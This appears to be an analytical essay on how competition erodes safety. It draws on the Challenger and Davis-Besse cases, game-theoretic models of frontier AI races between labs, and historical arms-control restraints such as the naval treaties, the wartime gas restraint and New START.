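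Hausman's result is weak evidence about the worst accidents, which are too rare to count. US law also limits how much a reactor's owner must pay after one. And because outages are costly, they can make owners less careful when the safe choice is to shut down. In 2001 the commission wanted the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to close by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks, but the owner persuaded it to wait until February. The inspection revealed that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money.

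### How damaged seals became acceptable at NASA

Large datasets can show how often safety lapses occur, but not how they develop inside an organisation. A presidential commission reconstructed in unusual detail the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber rings, called O-rings, to hold in the burning gas. The gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned into one. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, ran tests and calculations suggesting that a ring could lose even more material and still seal. The shuttle kept flying, and the working standard changed from no damage to limited damage.

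In January 1985, after the coldest shuttle launch so far, engineers found soot that had blown past a primary O-ring in a booster. That spring, a primary ring failed to seal on another flight, and gas burned the backup ring. NASA then required a fix before the next launch, but a manager waived this requirement for every later flight while Thiokol worked on a better design.

NASA was short of time and money. It had promised Congress a cheap shuttle that would fly often and earn money by carrying satellites, and Europe's Ariane rocket was competing for the same customers. It flew nine missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986. Stopping to redesign the joint would have wrecked the schedule, whereas a waiver did no visible harm. Each safe return also made the next waiver easier to defend. But even if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would have had a 38% chance of flying 24 missions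 safely, as it did before Challenger's last flight.

Temperatures below freezing were forecast for the next launch. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the joint temperature on the January 1985 flight. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. During a break in the discussion, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the company then approved the launch. Engineers normally had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, but that night they had to show that it was unsafe, and they could not. The next morning a joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

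The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the engineers could have made a much stronger case. They had discussed the temperatures of flights with damaged rings but not of flights without damage. All four flights below 66°F had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision for years, argues that managers followed the rules at each step and gradually came to see damage as normal, rather than knowingly gambling with the astronauts' lives. If she is right, asking staff whether they were cutting corners would not have revealed the problem, because they would honestly have said no.

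We can't tell from one accident how much the schedule mattered, because engineers with plenty of time might also have misread the evidence. But after the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators found that NASA had come to accept damage from falling foam in much the same way, again under budget and deadline pressure.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

Competition did little visible harm where owners bore the losses from most failures and a regulator could stop them, but it did more where other people bore the losses.

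| Question | Airlines and reactors | Garages and protein research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a failure? | Mainly the owner, except in the worst reactor accidents | Mainly other people | The lab for everyday faults, mainly other people for a catastrophe |
| Do customers want the shortcut? | No | Drivers want a pass | Often, if it means a more capable model sooner |
| Can a regulator stop unsafe work? | Yes | Only sometimes for garages; there is no such regulator in science | Rarely before release |
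| Do small failures give warning? | Often | Rarely | Often for everyday faults, perhaps not for new dangers |

A regulator needs to be able to detect misconduct. New York audited its vehicle inspection garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010, visiting each at least once, and garages still passed cars that should have failed. An AI regulator would have a similar problem if it only read a lab's own account of its tests. An aircraft maker must prove to an inspector that an airliner is safe before it can carry passengers, but the laws on safety frameworks in California, New York and Europe do not require labs to do the same before releasing a model.

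The first row probably matters most. An AI lab loses customers when its service goes down or its model gives useless answers, so it has reason to prevent these faults even in a fierce race. But if a model helps someone build a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who aren't the lab's customers, and the total could exceed what the lab could pay. The lab also can't count on fixing the mistake later, as the biologists did, because it may be unable to take back a model that others have copied.

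Pressure from rivals should therefore harm safety work least when it also makes a product more reliable, and most when it addresses dangers that no customer has noticed yet. A lab could cut the latter for years without any visible loss.

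## When does a race make cutting safety the rational choice?

Even a lab that can cut safety work without losing customers would suffer in a catastrophe. Several researchers have built formal models of AI races to find out when a lab would accept that risk. In these models, competitors cut safety under a wide range of conditions, even though they know the danger, have nothing against safety, and don't panic, run out of money or stop caring about others.

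### When the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

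A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". If e is 0, a team doesn't mind losing, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The name is slightly misleading because e in effect measures positional scarcity, so a company that wishes its rivals well but would go bankrupt if it came second also has a high e.

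Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, which is the chance that its own AI works. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of losing. Overtaking pays if

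s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

So the leader can choose a safety level up to Δ/e without losing the race. If Δ/e is more than 1, it can choose total safety. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the chance rises to 85%. If the lead stays at 0.3 but e falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

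The leader cuts safety here because the second team could overtake it, even if that team never tries. This differs from the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. With e = 1, even a leader who wrongly thinks its lead has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.2 will cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.2.

### Why more information can raise the risk

Now suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

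s = μ/(en).

More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases safety because differences in capability matter more, so cutting precautions is less likely to change who wins.

In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risks, because they have little hope of winning otherwise. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

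| What each team knows | Two teams (e = 1, μ = 2) | Five teams (e = 1, μ = 2) | Two teams (e = 0.5, μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team has to weigh a certain increase in risk against a small chance that cutting safety will change the result, but one that knows its rival is just behind can calculate exactly how much safety it can cut and still win.

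The last column shows that more information does not always increase the risk. When enmity and μ are both low, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and μ is high. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

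These results depend on each team choosing its safety level once. A team can use information to judge how close the race is, but not to check whether a rival is keeping a promise.

### A worked example

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes many rounds. Suppose two firms are competing for a prize of 10,000, which a careful firm needs 100 rounds to reach. In each round the firms also share a market worth 4, and a careful firm pays 1 for safety. A careless firm pays nothing and works 1.5 times as fast, so it finishes in about 67 rounds and gets a larger share of the market. But it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

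If both firms are careful, each gets half the prize, or 50 per round. Each also gets 2 from the market and pays 1 for safety, for a total of 51. If only one is careless, it takes the whole prize in 67 rounds, which is 150 per round, and another 2.4 from the market. The average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Firm is careless | 152.4 × (1 − p) | 77 × (1 − p) |

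(Without the prize and the setbacks, these are the round payoffs of the laboratory race that Fernández Domingos and Han ran.)

Both firms do better if both are careful than if both are careless when p is above 0.34 (51 > 77 × (1 − p)). But a firm with a careful rival gains by being careless when p is below 0.67 (152.4 × (1 − p) > 51), and a firm with a careless rival also does better by being careless unless p is above 0.99. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 0.34 and 0.67. At p = 0.5, each gets 51 if both are careful, but either could get 76.2 by cutting safety alone, so both cut it and get 38.5 each.

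Below 0.34, both firms prefer an all-out race, so neither would want an agreement to be careful. Above 0.67, a firm's best choice is to be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful too, and to cut safety if it doesn't.

Han and colleagues place the dilemma between 0.33 and 0.78. Their lower limit differs slightly because it leaves out the small sums from the market. Their upper limit is higher because they ask which behaviour spreads in a population of firms that copy whoever is doing best. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a firm gains nothing by cutting safety against a careful rival, but the only careful firm loses so much that carelessness still tends to spread.

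The threat of retaliation in later rounds barely deters carelessness here. If the rival starts out careful and then copies the firm's last move, a careless firm's payoff falls only from 152.4 × (1 − p) to 152.0 × (1 − p), because its first-round lead is enough to win the prize. If the race took a million rounds instead, the prize would be worth only 0.01 per round, so firms would care mainly about the market. The dilemma would then arise for p from 0.50 to 0.58 against a rival that was always careful, and would practically disappear against one that retaliated.

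Modest penalties don't help much either. If inspectors catch a careless firm in half of all rounds, and it earns nothing from the market in those rounds, the dilemma in the 100-round race still runs from 0.33 to 0.66. A penalty would have to put the prize at risk to make much difference.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation can do harm outside the dilemma, and that in some long races governments should even encourage risk-taking. But they measure social welfare by the competitors' average payoff, which leaves out everyone who isn't in the race. They found the same pattern in short races when a setback hurts the other competitors, but those versions leave out bystanders too. If a setback could kill bystanders, both firms' preference for racing when p is 0.2 doesn't justify letting them race.

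### Three labs dividing their compute

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a model closer to today's industry. Each of three labs divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research, so a lab can only increase capability research's share by taking compute from the other two. When racing, the labs use 45% of their compute for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research.

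The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger rises with capability and with the speed of progress, but it falls as the labs learn more about safety. Delay therefore lets the labs learn more about safety before they reach each dangerous level, but it also exposes them to the danger at that level for longer.

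Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the risk to be worth it. For the three labs together, the only loss from waiting is that profits arrive later, a loss Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The labs should therefore keep delaying until another month would reduce the cumulative hazard, roughly the total risk, by only 0.25%.

A lab deciding alone has two further incentives to hurry. The first is the hazard externality. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three labs, but each counts only its own loss, a third of the total. The second is the contest for commercial leadership. Some lab will win it however long they all take, but a lab that slows down alone is less likely to win. The lab therefore loses another 2.5% for each month it waits, for a total of 2.75%. Since it counts only a third of the benefit of waiting, it will wait another month only if doing so reduces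 the risk by three times that amount, or about 8.3%. This is 33 times the reduction the labs would require if they decided together.

| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
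| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule almost completely halts capability research. The takeoff still ends after 69 months because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so by then each lab has nearly 3,000 times its starting compute.

If only one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow down from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. If the lab instead cuts its research only to 10%, it achieves 30% of the benefit of a common rule at that level.

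When one lab slows down, its rivals may either slow down or speed up. Each rival is more likely to win, so it has more to protect and more reason to slow down, but it also faces a closer contest with the remaining competitor, which is a reason to speed up. With three labs, Gan finds that if one slows down slightly, the others slow down a little when the prize is worth more than three times what a lab keeps without winning, and speed up when it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a slight slowdown by one lab would have no effect on the others.

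Rules that only set how much compute goes to safety leave the incentive to hurry in place. If every lab had to devote 25% of its compute to safety, the labs would take that compute, and more, from customers and raise capability research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to slow the race.

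Most of these figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and then set the strength of the contest to make that the rational choice. We can therefore use the model to work out how much labs would have to value winning to race this fast, but not whether they do.

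In Gan's own checks, the results depend heavily on the inputs. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, makes the 50% share rational. If the labs learned nothing about safety over time, even a common rule would not slow them down, because delay would only prolong the danger. The main result still holds for a slower takeoff, since a common rule then stretches 36 months to 84.

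### How many rivals there are

In Gan's model, going from five labs to three lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 81% to 75%, but going from three to two lowers it to 53%. The first rival also mattered most at Chile's inspection garages.

In Gan's model, each new lab has its own compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more competition from the effect of more resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Adding firms still makes the race riskier in this model, because the industry spends more of the pool on speed and less on safety.

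With enough competitors, firms race even though they expect the result to be bad for them. Suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and its rivals' race already has a 40% chance of causing one. If the firm stays out, it can expect to lose 40. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 45%, but the firm gets a 30% chance of a prize worth 50, so it can expect to lose only 30. Joining is rational, although the firm would be better off if nobody raced. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* points out that this could explain why some company leaders warn about AI and call for regulation while investing billions in it.

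The number of firms also determines whether ending material scarcity makes the race safer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner. With few firms, extra resources, such as a grant of compute, can still reduce the risk, because the firms put some of them into safety. Once there are so many firms that the race has a negative expected value, extra resources increase the risk.

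Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about what one firm's restraint can achieve. They find that if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's main example, the rivals also slow down when one lab nearly stops, but not enough for that lab's restraint to replace a common rule.

### What rivals can see

A lab's strongest model may be one that it has not released. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied how this possibility affects restraint. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means keeping AI exactly level with safety research.

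For example, suppose a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 2% and lowers its rival's by 1%, safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and being ahead of safety research carries a constant risk of disaster. If that risk is below 0.5% a month, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 0.5% and 1%, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above 1%, pacing is still stable, but a permanent race no longer is.

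In the middle range, the threat of a race deters both firms from cheating, but only if they notice cheating soon enough. If firms see each other's progress six months late, a cheat can race for six months while its rival makes three months' worth of progress. By the time the rival responds, the cheat has a lasting lead. With a risk of 0.6% a month and firms that discount future profits by 3% a month, the paper's formula implies that firms keep pacing only if the delay is less than about nine months.

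Hidden progress makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but ignorance makes the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The results differ because the firms in the first model can keep changing their speed, so they can use information about their rivals to punish cheating. In practice, a lab that shows rivals its unreleased models would reveal both that it is keeping its promise and how close the race is.

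Catching cheats faster does not always help, either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop for good but suspect that their rival never will. If trust is low enough, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain. This resembles Karnofsky's fear that some companies would treat another lab's pause as an opportunity. Faster detection encourages a firm to stop first, because a rival willing to stop will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop. At intermediate levels of trust, better detection can therefore destroy an arrangement in which both firms stop together, well before detection is good enough for one firm to stop first.

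### Do the assumptions hold?

In all these models, safety slows a lab down. That may be wrong for some kinds of safety work, as it was for maintenance at nuclear reactors. But even a small advantage from cutting safety can be enough to create a dilemma. If the careless firm in the worked example were 10% faster instead of 50%, there would still be a dilemma for p between 0.11 and 0.55. If it were no faster, being careful would be the better choice once p was above about 0.02.

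The jump is so sharp because the slightly faster firm is certain to win the whole prize. A small lead matters less in Gan's contest, where a one-month head start among three evenly matched labs raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to only 35%. If the AI race is more like this, saving a little time is a much weaker reason to cut safety.

Customers might also pay extra for safety. At p = 0.5, a careful firm in the 100-round race would need another 25 per round to resist cheating a careful rival, which is more than six times the value of the whole market. In the million-round race it would need only 0.2 per round, or 5% of the market. Customers can therefore do a lot to keep companies careful in ordinary competition, but very little when a huge prize seems close. Gan leaves out customer revenue. Including it would give labs a reason to keep serving customers instead of moving compute into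 research, although they could also spend the revenue on more chips.

The models also differ in how bad a disaster is compared with losing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between racing and pausing, and a disaster can be worse than losing. If both think the danger is great enough, each will pause even if the other races. If they think the danger is lower, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will race while they pause. So leaders might stop racing if they came to believe the risk was higher, even if they wanted to win just as much as before.

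Finally, Han and colleagues assume that a careful firm gets no prize even if its careless rival suffers a setback. Suppose instead that whichever firm avoids a setback takes the prize, and that the two firms' setbacks are independent. At p = 0.6, a firm with a careless rival would then get about 61 per round by being careful and 49 by being careless, compared with 0.6 and 31 under the original rules. The dilemma disappears because the careful firm can wait for its rival to fail and then take the prize.

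Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make companies release AI too early to gain the advantages of being first, or wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments. Releasing too early becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more alike.

Waiting for a rival to fail makes sense only if everyone else survives the failure. A lab can profit from a competitor's product breaking down or leaking customers' data, but not from the catastrophes that Armstrong et al. and Gan consider, because those would destroy the careful labs too.

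## What happened to earlier restraints in wars and arms races?

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals can hold back together if each would soon notice the other cheating and could still respond. Governments have tried this kind of restraint in wars and arms races. One limit lasted through almost six years of fighting in Europe, but another broke on the day Britain declared war.

### The naval treaties

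After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships they could hardly afford. France and Italy had war damage to repair, and the American economy was in a deep recession. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, name money as the main reason these countries wanted to avoid a new arms race.

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers build no battleships for ten years, scrap many of their existing ones, and fix the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. Britain had the largest fleet but accepted because it expected to come third if the arms race continued.

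The ratio was harder for Japan to accept. Its planners assumed that an attacking fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be about 50% stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70% of America's tonnage, the American fleet would be only 43% stronger, but if Japan had 60%, it would be 67% stronger. American planners had made much the same calculation, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), and insisted on 60%.

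Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, overruled his own officers and accepted limits on Japan's fleet. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify their Pacific islands any further, so an American fleet would have to fight far from a good base. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō also saw that a treaty would shrink a richer rival's fleet. The Japanese delegates spoke openly about money, and The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes their wish "to escape the burden of defense that stifles our industry." Somogyi and Blanton write that Japan's lack of raw materials was another reason to avoid a race.

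The five powers signed the treaty in February 1922, scrapped ships as it required and cut their naval budgets. But they competed in the kinds of ship it did not limit, especially cruisers. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on limits for these ships. After the 1929 crash, governments tried again, because most of them believed cutting spending would restore prosperity. The London treaty of 1930 gave Japan almost 70% of American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, needed the emperor's help to get it approved. Weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died the following year.

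By 1936, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, leaders had come to believe that government spending, even on warships, would revive their economies. President Roosevelt had put nearly $250 million into new ships soon after taking office. The Depression therefore encouraged naval limits in 1930 and naval building a few years later, depending on what governments thought would end it.

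Navies had also become measures of rank. After years of haggling over ratios, many Japanese officers saw 5:3 as an insult as well as a danger, and Japan demanded parity. The United States and Britain refused, and in January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out. The scarcity here was positional, so more money could not have settled the dispute. Japan could gain equality only if the other two gave up their superiority.

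Japan's dependence on imports now worked against restraint too. In the 1920s it could pay for oil and iron with its exports. During the Depression the price of silk, a major export, collapsed, and other countries raised their tariffs. Many officers concluded that Japan had to control its own supplies, and in 1931 the army seized Manchuria. Further conquest would require a navy strong enough to stop the United States from interfering. Japan had also lacked raw materials in 1921, but at that time it expected to keep buying them. Lenders and debtors in the Russian Pale had also got along only while they expected to keep doing business.

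Economic pressure did not make Japan's exit from the treaties inevitable. Opponents of the treaties had pushed supporters out of senior naval posts, and few politicians dared to resist after several assassinations. American and British leaders also made little effort to save the treaties because they were sure they would win an arms race.

### Submarines and merchant ships

The London treaty also forbade submarines to sink merchant or passenger ships without first making sure that the people on board were safe. People still remembered Germany's submarine campaign of 1917. Early that year, a British blockade had left Germany short of food, and German admirals calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. Germany lifted its restrictions on submarine attacks in February, but Britain did not give in, and the United States declared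 war on Germany in April.

According to Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), Hitler wanted to avoid repeating this mistake and ordered submarines to obey the rules. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner Athenia, killing 112 people. The submarine's captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed ship, but the evening was clear, the liner was only about 800 yards away, and he could have checked at little risk.

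Legro, a political scientist, attributes the attack to military culture, meaning a service's shared beliefs about how to win wars. German submariners had trained to attack merchant ships and never miss an opportunity, and they received instructions on the legal procedure only on the eve of war. British admirals looked down on submarines and trained them to attack warships. In December 1939 the British submarine Salmon met the German liner Bremen and surfaced to stop it, as the law required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine away. The liner was carrying troops, so the Salmon could legally have sunk it without warning.

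Britain treated the sinking of the Athenia as deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the rules. German submariners then cited these measures when they asked for permission to attack freely. By October Germany had largely abandoned the rules in its war with Britain, and Britain abandoned them the following spring.

Culture explains the sinking of the Athenia better than it explains governments' later deliberate decisions. The US Navy also preferred battleships, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Britain and Japan were both islands that depended on imports, so their enemies stood to gain a great deal by sinking merchant ships. The American decision does not refute Legro's article, which is mainly about accidents, but it suggests that culture matters less when the military gain is large.

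### Bombing cities

Britain and Germany also began the war with an understanding that they would not bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940, though historians disagree about whether these counted as defended cities. British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach in Germany on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly without the government's permission. The government approved a wider offensive on 15 May. Germany did not immediately retaliate.

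On 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city instead, killing four people. The next day Churchill ordered a raid on Berlin by about 100 bombers. In September Germany began the sustained bombing of London.

Legro again points to culture. German airmen mainly prepared to support the army, so they had little reason to use a British raid as an excuse. The leaders of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) had believed since the First World War that bombing could break a nation's will to fight. One of them put bombing's effect on morale at 20 times its material effect.

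Britain was also short of ways to attack Germany other than bombing. It had lost its foothold in France, and in July 1940 Churchill wrote of a devastating bomber offensive, "without which I do not see a way through." The shortage was real, but the RAF had helped to create it by preparing for little besides bombing.

Even a government that wanted to keep the limit on bombing found it hard, because factories stood among houses and crews flying at night could not aim well. A British review in 1941 found that only about one in three crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The enemy could not tell from where the bombs fell what the crews had meant to hit.

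### Poison gas

Both sides in the Second World War expected gas attacks. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its production, and by 1945 the two sides had stockpiled half a million tons of chemical weapons, according to von Hippel (2022). That was five times as much as armies had used in the First World War. Apart from a few minor incidents, neither side used gas on Europe's battlefields.

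Governments in the Second World War had plenty of pretexts for starting gas warfare. Polish troops defending a bridge in 1939 killed several Germans with mustard gas. In December 1943 German bombs set fire to an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari, and the gas killed at least 83 servicemen and an unknown number of civilians. In April 1945 an accident at a German depot contaminated the land for 20 kilometres around. Each time, the governments played down the incident or tried to hide it.

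In Legro's view, this happened because neither side's armed forces liked gas. Gas slowed the fast advances that German generals wanted. British officers disliked working with civilian chemists, and the RAF did not want gas bombs to replace explosives. The German high command therefore assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered the attack at the bridge, whereas Britain had treated the accidental raid on London as deliberate.

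Von Hippel thinks fear of retaliation mattered most. In May 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to use gas on Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. A year later Hitler discussed using tabun, a new nerve gas, against Soviet troops. The chemist Otto Ambros advised against it, arguing that the Allies knew about tabun and could make more of it than Germany could. The Allies actually had no nerve gas. Ambros may have been misled because American journals had stopped publishing related research, which military censors were suppressing to keep the insecticide DDT secret. A false belief about a rival's strength helped preserve restraint here, although such beliefs more often fuel arms races.

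The threat of retaliation explains well where armies used gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not respond with gas. But Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though both could retaliate. The two explanations work best together, since a smaller threat can deter commanders from using a weapon they don't want. When Churchill considered using gas against German cities in July 1944, the military chiefs opposed it.

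The economist Thomas Schelling suggested another reason, which is that "no gas" is a simple rule and anyone can tell when an enemy has broken it. A rule that allowed some gas in some places would have led to disputes like those over which bombs had fallen on cities by mistake.

Shortages may also have helped keep Germany from using gas. Legro (2000) writes in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that a growing lack of raw materials led Germany to put less emphasis on gas. According to University of Texas at Austin's *The Military Conflict*, Hermann Göring said at the Nuremberg trials that Germany held back because it was short of fuel, relied on horses to carry supplies, and had no gas masks that would fit them. Göring was on trial for his life, so his account is weak evidence.

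Germany did not use gas on the battlefield in 1945 even though it was losing the war, which is evidence against the idea that losing makes people reckless. It used scarce transport to move its chemical weapons away from the advancing Allies. Some historians suspect that Hitler ordered gas attacks and that officers ignored the order. Hitler had nothing left to protect, but many of the officers expected to survive the war. Their restraint had little to do with morality, since the same state murdered millions of people with gas in its camps, where the victims could not retaliate.

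### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In 1955 the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same few long-range bombers past foreign observers twice at an air show. American intelligence soon predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred by about 1960. American spy planes found far fewer, and the Soviet Union never built the large force the Americans had feared.

The fear then shifted to missiles. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that it was turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States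 already had several dozen.

The American build-up continued even after better information showed that the United States was not short of missiles. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the air force and its supporters in Congress had wanted even more. Fear of a shortage that did not exist thus helped to leave the Soviet Union short of missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

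### The nuclear test moratorium

Being behind may also have helped to end the moratorium on nuclear tests. From November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban, but they never signed an agreement to pause. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had made no promise to refrain from testing, tested its first bomb in 1960.

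On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began two days later. It set off more than 50 explosions that autumn, including the largest in history. The United States followed within two weeks. Khrushchev was in a dangerous dispute with Kennedy over Berlin, had far fewer missiles than he pretended, and faced pressure from his own military and scientists. It is hard to say which of these mattered most in his decision.

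Other countries could easily detect explosions in the atmosphere, and the United States could respond with its own tests, but these threats did not stop a government that badly wanted to test. In 1963 the three countries agreed to a narrower ban, which allowed tests underground. Those were the hardest to detect from abroad, and the Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the United States wanted. The narrower ban has lasted much longer, perhaps because it let weapons development continue.

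### The Soviet germ weapons programme

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, countries promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. The United States had already renounced them in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons made them seem unnecessary. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people.

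The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections, a weakness that any AI agreement could easily share. It also allowed research for defence, and the equipment that grows germs for vaccines can grow them for weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet weapons programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

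People who worked in the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, an honest government had no good way to prove them wrong. Lack of money does not explain this breach, since the programme was expensive for a country with a struggling economy.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

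President Putin had offered to keep to New START's central limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement, but President Trump turned this down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American secretary of state called instead for a "new era" of arms control that included China. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

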